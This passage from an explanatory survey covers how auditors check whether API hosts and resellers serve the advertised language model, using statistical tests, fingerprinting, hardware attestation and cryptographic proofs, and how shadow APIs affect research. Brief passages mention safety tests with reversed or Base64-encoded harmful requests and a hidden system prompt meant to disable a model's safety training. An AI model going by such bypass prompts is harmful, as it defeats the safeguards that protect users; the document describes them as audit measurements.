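Hosts may not have become more honest between 2024 and 2026, even though the rate of 11 in 31 looks much worse than the 92 matches in 96 that Parikh found on OpenRouter in October 2026. Parikh's standard was looser, and a host could run a quantized copy or use the wrong temperature and still meet it.

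### How the comparison works

The test needs a measure of how different two piles of text are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their kernel lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to the same prompt, $L$ is the maximum length, and the term in the sum is 1 if the characters at position $i$ match and 0 otherwise. If $P$ is the distribution of the reference model's answers and $Q$ that of the host's, the discrepancy is

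$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the reference model, and the second is the same average for the host. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from the reference model and an answer from the host. If the host runs the reference model, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

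Suppose the prompt asks for any three-letter word. The reference model returns "cat", "cat", "cat" and "car", and the host returns "dog", "dog", "dog" and "dig". Among the six pairs of reference answers, three match in all three letters and three match in two, so the average is 2.5. The host's average is also 2.5. No reference answer matches a host answer in any position, so the average for mixed pairs is zero. The estimated discrepancy is 2.5 + 2.5 − 0 = 5.

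A discrepancy of 5 is large if chance alone would rarely produce it. A permutation test checks this by removing the labels from the eight answers and dividing them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If the host and the reference model were the same, every division would be equally likely. Only two of the 70 give a discrepancy as high as 5: the original division and its mirror image. The p-value, the proportion of divisions at least as extreme as the observed one, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would reject the claim that the two models are the same.

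If the host had returned "cat" instead of "dig", the discrepancy would have fallen to about 2.6. Ten of the 70 divisions reach that value, so the p-value would have been 0.14 and the auditor could not have rejected the hypothesis that the host runs the advertised model. Answers from similar models normally overlap like this, so real audits need hundreds of them.

With 250 answers on each side, there are too many divisions to list, so a program tries a random selection. For the main audit, the researchers used a slower method, in which they drew two fresh sets of answers from the reference model and computed the discrepancy between them. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how large a discrepancy arises by chance. Permutation gave similar results in their checks and needs fewer reference answers.

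Counting matching positions can miss real differences between models. If one model returns "AA" or "BB" with equal probability and another returns "AB" or "BA" with equal probability, each letter is equally common at each position in both, so the discrepancy is zero even though the two models never give the same answer. Other kernels can detect any difference, given enough data. The simplest of these counts only identical answers, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two alike. The researchers chose the position-matching kernel despite its limitation because it had the highest power at small sample sizes.

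### One request per prompt

A dishonest host could try to recognise audit requests and send them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Few ordinary customers send the same fragment of Wikipedia ten times and ask for a continuation, so a host could recognise an audit that does. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the host only once and can use ordinary conversations as prompts.

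The auditor sends the same prompt to the reference model 100 times and ranks the host's single answer among those 100 by a score that measures how unlikely each answer's tokens are under the reference model. At each position in an answer, the test ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely according to the reference model and records the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and one with many unlikely tokens scores higher.

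If the host runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100. Over many prompts, the host's relative positions, between 0 and 1, should then be spread evenly. A host that runs a damaged copy may produce surprising tokens too often, so its positions will bunch towards 1. A host that runs the model at too low a temperature will have positions bunched towards 0. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

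$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

$n$ is the number of prompts, and $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the positions sorted from lowest to highest. The fraction inside the brackets is where the $k$-th position would be if the positions were evenly spaced. With four prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of about 0.02, and positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. The auditor rejects the host's claim if a value at least that high would occur less than 5% of the time with a genuine model.

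The researchers compared the rank-based test with the MMD test, limiting each to 100 requests to the host. The rank-based test used 100 prompts once each, and the MMD test used 10 prompts ten times each. The researchers varied the share of requests that the simulated host sent to an altered model from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a useless one about 0.05, the rate of false alarms.

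| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better than the MMD test on all three 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies. Hidden system prompts were easier to detect. When the simulated host added a prompt designed to switch off the model's safety training, the rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90 and the MMD test scored 0.75 to 0.82.

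On live services, both tests found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B as served by the hosts Nebius and Novita. Their results differed for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face, where the MMD test rejected every time and the rank-based test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one position to the left, so hardly any lined up with the reference. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%. A customer would not care about the missing space, so the rank-based test's result was more useful here.

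To gain this advantage, the auditor needs 10,000 answers from the reference model for 100 requests to the host. The researchers also did not test a host that knows exactly how the audit works. Such a host could still recognise prompts from a public collection, including the one used in these experiments. *Ventor-QTest* points out that a host with a list of the prompts can defeat any audit restricted to that list. An auditor is better off using genuine, unpublished requests, such as a company's own.

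Both tests need a reference model, so they don't work on proprietary models, including those that resellers offer through shadow APIs. They also show only whether an endpoint matches that reference. Identifying which of many models is behind it requires a fingerprint.

### Why subtle substitutions escape

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues looked for easy ways a dishonest host could defeat each kind of check. Quantization alone was often enough. They trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time.

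Standard benchmarks were little better at detecting the substitution. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original. A change that no benchmark can detect may not matter much to a buyer who only wants good answers, but it matters more to a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment exactly or a customer who paid extra for full precision.

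A host can also mix models. Cai and colleagues simulated one that sent some requests for a 70-billion-weight Llama model to an 8-bit copy. When only 20% of the answers came from the copy, the MMD test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. This happens because the discrepancy the test measures is a squared distance. If a fifth of the answers come from the other model, the discrepancy shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its full size, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many answers. An audit like Gao's would need more than 6,000 on each side instead of 250.

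The size of the model also matters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reanalysed the answers Gao's team published, using a simple classifier based on short sequences of characters. The classifier separated both the 4-bit and the 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8B model.

#### Numerical noise

Some hosts return the probability of each token along with the text. These probabilities should be much better evidence of which model is running than the text alone, because a single answer contains dozens of them and a tester can compare them with the reference model's probabilities for the same text. If the weights were identical and computers did exact arithmetic, all the probabilities would match.

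Rounding varies with the chip and the software version as well as the batch size. Cai and colleagues ran one model with different software on two types of Nvidia chip and found visible differences in the probabilities within the first 20 tokens. They also sent 100 questions to commercial hosts with random sampling turned off, and no host's output ever exactly matched that of their own copy. A small mismatch could therefore come from quantization or from a different chip, and an outside auditor doesn't know which chip the host uses.

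In the first version of their paper, the researchers called this method the strongest of the software checks, but in the abstract of the later version they conclude that the variation found in commercial services defeats it. Many hosts don't return the probabilities anyway. Of the eight hosts of open models that the researchers listed in March 2025, three returned none and one returned only the probability of the chosen token.

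Chauvin's team avoided part of the problem by comparing endpoints with their own past behaviour instead of with a reference model. This method can reveal that an endpoint has changed, but not whether the host ran the advertised model to begin with.

An auditor can remove much of the uncertainty if the host shares its seed, the starting value that determines the pseudorandom numbers used to pick each token. With the seed and the weights, the auditor can repeat the same draws, so nearly every token should match. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check individual tokens. The method detected 4-bit quantization even when the honest comparison group included several types of chip and software, but it sometimes missed small errors, such as a temperature that was off by 0.1. A host that wants to hide something has little reason to share its seeds, so the method is more useful to honest hosts that want to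 show they run the advertised model or find their own faults.

### Checks by the developer

A developer who publishes weights also has a stake in how others run them, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, kept receiving reports of odd benchmark scores after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of them to wrong settings, such as temperature. Further tests showed widespread differences between other companies' services and Moonshot's own API.

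Moonshot responded with a public tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. It first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs tests that tend to expose particular faults. For example, a set of competition mathematics problems requires very long answers, in which errors from quantization or faulty memory handling can build up. Another test checks whether the model calls external tools at the right moments and in the right format. Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so the tool suits a host preparing a launch better than a customer choosing where to send a few requests.

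Some failures don't come from hosts cutting costs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM, a popular program for running models. The article advises using copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates newer than a particular update. A host that downloaded the model before that update could have had the right weights and still called tools badly.

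Public monitoring could make such faults visible to customers. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes a running score for each endpoint, based on how closely its token probabilities match those of the developer's own service on 1,024 fixed prompts. A score of 99.5 or more out of 100 counts as faithful, and anything below 95 as "quantized or modified". Hosts lose no points for quantization that they disclose, such as by adding "FP8" to the model's name. That rule seems right, because a cheap 8-bit copy may suit many jobs well, as long as the customer knows what it is.

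### Attestation by the host's hardware

Attestation replaces the comparison of answers with a signed statement from the host's hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Intel and AMD offer this in server processors, and Nvidia in its recent Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Cai and colleagues describe how a host can combine the two:

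1. The host starts a virtual machine in the protected area. The processor measures the software as it loads, by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The inference program computes a hash of the model's weights and checks it against the expected value.
3. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the protected area.
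4. The processor signs a report that contains the hash of the software. The host publishes it with the details of the program's public key.
5. The user's software checks the signature, compares the hash in the report with the hash of the published source code after compiling it, and opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can read.

The measured software must include the expected hash of the weights, or the host could change that hash. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the measured software fixes the exact revision of the model and the hashes of its files. It also checks that the GPU is in its protected mode before the model starts.

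For Llama, a user can download Meta's weights and compute the hash independently. A file of 4-bit weights would have a different hash, so attestation can detect quantization that text tests miss. But if the program quantizes the weights after loading them, the report would still show the correct file, and only someone who reads the source code would notice.

Attestation can also work for private weights, though it proves less. Customers can use a hash to check whether a file has changed, but not whether it is the model the company advertised. When users complained in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had become less intelligent, two matching hashes would have shown that the weights were the same.

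#### Speed

Protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU with and without it. For a single user, speed fell 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works, total output fell only 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, a difference no reader would notice. These figures come from one small model on one GPU, so they don't establish how much protection would slow a model that runs across many GPUs.

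#### Whom the user still has to trust

Attestation of this kind requires the user to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the host's word. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets through side effects such as timing. According to Song, this attestation also does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

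Someone must also read the source code to confirm that it does what the host claims. Few customers will do this themselves, so most rely on outside experts or the host's reputation. In the system from *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, users also rely on the measured software to check the GPU's evidence for them.

#### Receipts for individual answers

An attestation report describes a machine, whereas a client reading a consultant's report a year later wants to know about one piece of text. A signed response receipt connects the two. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives a formula for one:

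$$\sigma_{\mathrm{inf}}=\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{att}}\big(\text{'InfAtt'},\,h(\pi,\sigma_{\mathrm{in}},\sigma_{\mathcal{M}},y)\big)$$

The protected hardware computes a hash $h$ of the system prompt $\pi$, a signed record of the inputs $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$, a signed record of the model $\sigma_{\mathcal{M}}$ and the answer $y$. It then signs the hash, with a label that marks it as a record of inference. Changing any of the four would invalidate the signature. The signed receipt is strong evidence for an unedited answer, but correcting even a comma changes the hash and makes the receipt useless for the edited version, so the consultant would have to keep the original answer along with the receipt.

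The value of a receipt depends on who signs it and what the signer can observe. If a host signs with an ordinary key outside protected hardware, the receipt is still only the host's own claim. Even a gateway that runs in protected hardware may be unable to detect which weights the model's provider used. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested an attested gateway with 30 live requests to a model listed as `gpt-5.5`. Checking the attestation and setting up the encrypted session each took about 5 milliseconds or less in nearly all cases, while the answers took more than 3 seconds. The signed records can show that the gateway passed on the request and the answer faithfully, but the model name in them is only what the provider reported.

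#### Use in 2026

Customers can already buy attested inference, mostly from specialist companies. Phala, which sells access to models in protected hardware, has offered Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B since May 2026 through another company, NEAR AI. Phala's *Google: Gemma 4 31B* (2026) lists a price of $0.46 per million output tokens and offers an attestation report for the gateway and a signed receipt with hashes. Phala advises customers to verify both with suitable software, because they offer no protection unless someone checks them. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey note by the developer dcolley (2026), describes a similar product from the company Tinfoil, which ties a record of the weights to the measured software.

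Most buyers of open models still have no such evidence. The technology exists and the loss of speed is small, so the main obstacle is getting hosts to offer it. To do so, they must use the right chips, publish their inference software and maintain a list of valid hashes through every update. A host that has customized its software to be faster than its competitors' may not want to publish it.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

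A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip manufacturer. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that commits it to those exact weights without necessarily revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model with those weights produced the answer. The customer can check the proof without running the model, and faking one is practically impossible.

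The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. An early system for language models, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Newer systems handle much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It proves answers from a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, and keeps the weights secret. According to Song, a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to process the same text. By default, each proof covers only one token of the answer.

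Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves a whole answer was computed correctly, including the random choice of each token. For Qwen2.5-32B and a text of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Generating that many tokens with a model of similar size costs about 0.2 cents at Phala's price, so the proof costs roughly thirty times as much as the answer. The proof is a 135-megabyte file that takes 19 seconds to check. It also leaks a little information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models. A bank might pay for such a proof to audit a disputed decision, but probably not for every chat message.

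Proving only a random sample of the computation, as Song's FlashProve-Next does, reduces the computing needed for a proof. At its default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation for every answer without being caught. These settings are adequate for catching a host that replaces the whole model, since almost all of the computation would then be wrong, but they would not catch a host that uses a cheaper model for 40% of the tokens.

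Sable and FlashProve also change the model the customer gets. Their mathematics requires whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, so the host has to run a converted version. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token as the original at 86% of positions. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Published scores belong to the original model, so a buyer who wants proof of the model's identity also needs test scores for the converted version.

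## Resold model access in research papers

The weights of GPT-5 and Gemini are private, unlike Llama's, so an auditor who doubts a reseller has to compare its answers with those from the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for shadow APIs, which are resold services with no documented route to the official model. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of the services. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they checked failed a fingerprint test, and some endpoints scored far below the official model.

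### Why researchers use shadow APIs

Many researchers cannot buy access directly. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic prohibits sales to regions it does not support. Researchers in China write many of the papers at major AI conferences, so many people want to study models they cannot officially use. Other researchers lack an accepted payment method or find the official prices too high.

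A reseller gets around these obstacles by using its own account. The customer pays the reseller, often through Alipay or WeChat, then changes one web address in their program and keeps the official model name. OpenAI's terms forbid this kind of resale. Zhang and colleagues did not count OpenRouter or Microsoft's Azure as shadow APIs, because both document where requests go.

One of the three tested services charged about 28% less than the official price for OpenAI and Google models. Another charged 9% more, so its customers were probably using it to get access rather than to save money.

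### How the researchers found 17 services

The search began with 2,113 papers with public code from the 2024 editions of ICLR and ACL, two large conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these projects, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 (23%) called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those APIs' addresses, collected any new ones from the projects they found, and repeated the search until no new services appeared.

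Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the 187 papers they found. Papers linked to the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025. The 23% is a better guide than the 187 to how common the practice was, because the wider search looked only for users of known services. The 23% still covers only two conferences in one year, and an address in a paper's code does not prove that the authors used it for the published results.

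Customers usually could not find out who ran these services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. One of those 15 came from a laboratory at a Chinese university and listed the source of some of its models as unknown. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the study.

### The audit of three services

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three services, which they called A, E and H, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They ran the same tests three times on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, through each service and through the official APIs. Service E drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its endpoints as degraded or unstable. The researchers bought access only to those labelled official, so E's other endpoints may be worse than the results suggest.

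On competition mathematics and difficult science questions, average accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below the official API at E, 6.5 at H and 9.8 at A. Some individual gaps were much larger. At A, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower in mathematics than it did through Google.

On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the services than through Google's API. By contrast, GPT-5 mini's results through the services agreed with the official API's on 92% to 95% of the medical questions.

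The reason Gemini 2.5 Flash did so badly is unclear. The fingerprint test identified the right model at all three endpoints. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have cut its thinking time to save money. That should affect mathematics most, but the MMD test from the Llama audit found no difference in this model's mathematics answers at any of the three services. The test may have missed a real difference. The almost identical failures at the three services could also come from a shared supplier, or from a test setting that the resellers' software handled differently from Google's.

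#### Safety tests

The researchers also sent harmful requests in disguised forms and used another model to score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. When they reversed the characters in one set of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and 0.67 or 0.68 through the three services. A safety researcher who used any of these services would have underestimated how well this attack works on Google's model. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the resold model was safer, because a weaker model might fail to decode the reversed text.

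Some differences went the other way. On requests encoded in Base64, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through service A, twice its score of 0.02 through OpenAI, though both scores are very low.

#### Fingerprints

To identify the models, the researchers used LLMmap, which sends prepared questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. The table shows the closest model for each endpoint. A weak match means the answers were closest to the right model but unusually far from its official answers.

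| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5 mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
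| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

The study's failure rate of 45.83% comes from 11 mismatches, but they are not equally convincing. Four of them point to a more expensive model than the one sold, which a reseller usually has little reason to supply. Service A may be an exception because it charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash cost.

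The GPT-5 result is also doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, yet the endpoints that resembled it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3% of the same problems when the researchers tested it. GLM-4-9B could hardly have produced the endpoints' scores, so either the services used different models for different requests or the fingerprint was wrong.

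The evidence against service A's DeepSeek-Reasoner is much stronger. Its fingerprint matched DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering. Its mathematics score fell by 39 points, and the MMD test also found a difference.

#### Difference, substitution and intent

According to Zhang and colleagues, a lower score or a failed MMD test shows that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but it doesn't identify the cause. They treat a fingerprint as evidence of substitution only if it matches a specific other model, and even then not as proof. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when a company sells such an endpoint under the official name.

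That term describes the mismatch between the name and the evidence and does not imply that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A reseller might have bought access from another reseller without knowing which model it would get.

The findings on use and anonymous operators cover all 17 services. The findings on scores, safety and fingerprints cover only services A, E and H, so they do not show that 46% of shadow API endpoints serve the wrong model.

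### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for "knowledge-boundary fingerprinting", checks a reseller with factual questions that the official model can only just answer. Most models know the boiling point of water, so that question can't distinguish between them. If the question is too obscure, a model may give a different number every time. The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane falls between these extremes, and GPT-5.4 consistently gave it as 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be correct. A mistake that one model makes every time can be very useful, because other models are less likely to make it.

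In a test of four models, each repeated its own answers to these borderline questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Different models agreed much more often on common facts. On very obscure facts, a model repeated its own answers less than half the time.

To prepare an audit, the official model proposes facts with numerical answers. The auditor asks about each fact several times under slightly different conditions and keeps those with stable answers. For most models, the auditor also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way. The official model then answers the remaining questions again, to show how often it disagrees with itself. The auditor adds a margin for chance and uses the result, $p_0$, as the highest error rate to expect from an honest reseller. If $k$ of the reseller's $n$ valid answers disagree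 with the stored ones, the auditor calculates

$$p=\Pr(X\ge k),\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p_0)$$

This is the probability of at least $k$ disagreements if each answer disagrees with probability $p_0$. The auditor flags the endpoint if this probability is below 5%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the official model's answers differed from its stored ones on about three. With the margin added, the allowed rate of differences, $p_0$, is about 4.4%, so an honest reseller's answers should differ on about ten questions at most, give or take a few. One reseller's answers differed on about 30 questions (13.4%). At a rate of 4.4%, a result that high would occur less than once in a million audits.

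In tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another in the same or a lower price class, and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. It also works when a reseller adds a system prompt or changes the temperature, since neither has much effect on which factual questions a model answers correctly. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

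LLMmap did worse in the same comparison, wrongly flagging 5 of the 16 genuine endpoints, although Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% in their own controlled test. Fang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their result is another reason to treat the 45.83% failure rate with caution.

#### Results from real resellers

Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints at six resellers and flagged seven, two only narrowly. Six of the seven sold Claude models and one sold GLM-4.7. None of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints was flagged. For Claude Opus 4.6, the worst reseller's answers disagreed with the stored answers on 48% of questions, while the model's own error rate was 4.3%.

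Seven resellers offered the same Claude models at a low price and a higher one. The low-priced version of Opus failed at five resellers and the higher-priced version at one. Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints, but that sample was small and the models in it very different. Comparing the two prices within each reseller is more useful to a buyer, and suggests an unusually cheap version of an expensive model deserves suspicion.

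A flag from KBF, like a failed MMD test, does not identify the replacement model or prove intent. A pass isn't conclusive either, because a reseller might recognise the questions, but auditors can keep generating new ones.

### Gateways that swap some requests

A reseller can save money with less risk of discovery by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls this dilution and proposes an audit called IRIS to detect it. The auditor asks for random numbers, such as a string of eight digits. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ, so some strings are typical of one model and rare for another.

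Suppose the reseller sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to a cheaper model, and a proportion $q$ of that model's answers are ones the genuine model almost never gives. The number of requests needed to see at least one such answer, with a probability $\delta$ of missing them all, is

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

If half of the cheaper model's answers are distinctive and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing the swap, IRIS needs 30 requests when the reseller diverts 20% of them and 60 when it diverts 10%. Halving the diverted share would roughly quadruple the number of requests the MMD test needs. IRIS loses this advantage when the two models tend to answer similarly.

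The researchers tested the audit by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% dilution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related, as within the Qwen3 family. A dishonest reseller might well choose such a pair, since customers would also be less likely to notice a cheaper relative of the advertised model.

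IRIS can also estimate the share of diverted requests. If $\alpha$ is the rate at which the genuine model gives suspicious answers and $f$ is the rate the auditor observes, then

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 2%, $q$ at 52% and $f$ at 17%, the estimate is 30%. In the experiments, the estimate was typically off by about 4 percentage points when the auditor already had samples from the cheaper model.

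In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF also detected dilution 95% of the time when the reseller diverted between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. Both methods assume that the reseller chooses requests at random. If it sends only easy requests to the cheaper model, a request for eight random digits will probably be among them, and the estimate will be too high. Fang and colleagues also found that IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints in their tests, a much higher rate than its developers reported.

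Neither set of simulations shows how often real resellers dilute. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the three services they tested switched models over time, so a service that passed in November might have failed in January.

### Consequences for published results

Zhang and colleagues tested the services but did not repeat the 187 papers' experiments, so their research does not show which published findings are wrong. They notified authors but did not name the papers, since most authors could not have known about the risk when they wrote them.

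Resold access is most dangerous for papers that report how well a named model performs. A paper that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through one of the three services might have reported 37% on medical questions, and a hospital might then have rejected a model that scores 84% through Google. Papers that compare two prompts on the same endpoint are less vulnerable, as long as the model behind it stayed the same, though their authors may not know which model the better prompt works on.

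Repeating the original experiment may no longer be possible, because four of the services have closed. A researcher who runs the code through the official API and gets a different result can't easily tell whether the cause is a substituted model, a later update or a mistake in the first study.

Uncertainty about versions also affects reviews that combine many studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Bing Zhang (2026) criticised a review of language models in mental health care for pooling results under the name "GPT-4", which covered several snapshots with different behaviour. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the review, agreed that the name could cover different versions and said they had grouped the models as closely as the original papers allowed.

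### How often papers identify the model

Most radiology papers on large language models do not give enough detail to identify the exact model used. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version and only 35.8% gave the date of access. Only a quarter reported whether the researchers had used an API. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the answers came from ChatGPT, with its own instructions and routing, or from a model the researchers had selected by name.

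Reporting did not improve after July 2024, when the first of two guidelines for such studies appeared. The share of papers that gave their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. But the review covered only about five months after that date, and many of the later papers were probably finished before their authors could have read the guidelines.

*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that the share of software engineering papers reporting settings such as temperature rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. But *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that problems with model versions had become more common since 2023, as more researchers used commercial APIs without fixed model names. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) identified eight studies that referred to their model only as "ChatGPT" or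 "LLM".

Even an exact model name is much less useful once the company removes the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third came out after Anthropic withdrew the model.

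### What reporting guidelines ask for

Under recent guidelines, a model's everyday name is not enough. Mese and colleagues (2026) published REFINE, a checklist for medical research. Its first item is to report the model's name, developer, exact version or API identifier (for example, "GPT-5-2025-08-07"), release date and training cutoff. If there is no official release date, authors should give the date they used the model.

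*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) asks researchers to report the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and date of access. It also asks them to run each task several times and report how much the results vary. Because models rarely give the same answer twice, a later study counts as a successful replication if its results fall within a range set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average.

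Commercial products sometimes don't reveal this information. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells researchers to report whatever is available and list the rest as a limitation. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others will need to repeat years later, and archiving a copy of the weights alongside the paper.

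A researcher can follow the advice on naming models and still report the wrong one. Someone who bought GPT-5 from a shadow API could enter "GPT-5-2025-08-07" in the REFINE checklist in good faith, because that was the name in the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask authors to publish the endpoint's full web address and price tier, along with the version and date. They recommend testing a resold endpoint before the experiment, repeating a few of the tests every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw responses so others can examine them.

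Their full procedure is a lot of work for a small project, and a researcher with official access doesn't need most of it. Recording the version and date takes a few minutes. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, a study of 1,573 therapy sessions, the researchers recorded the exact version and access date of each of the six models, fixed the versions in their published code and released every prompt. They still warned that the companies could change how the models behave, and that switching models would change some of the measurements.

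## Identifying a model from its answers

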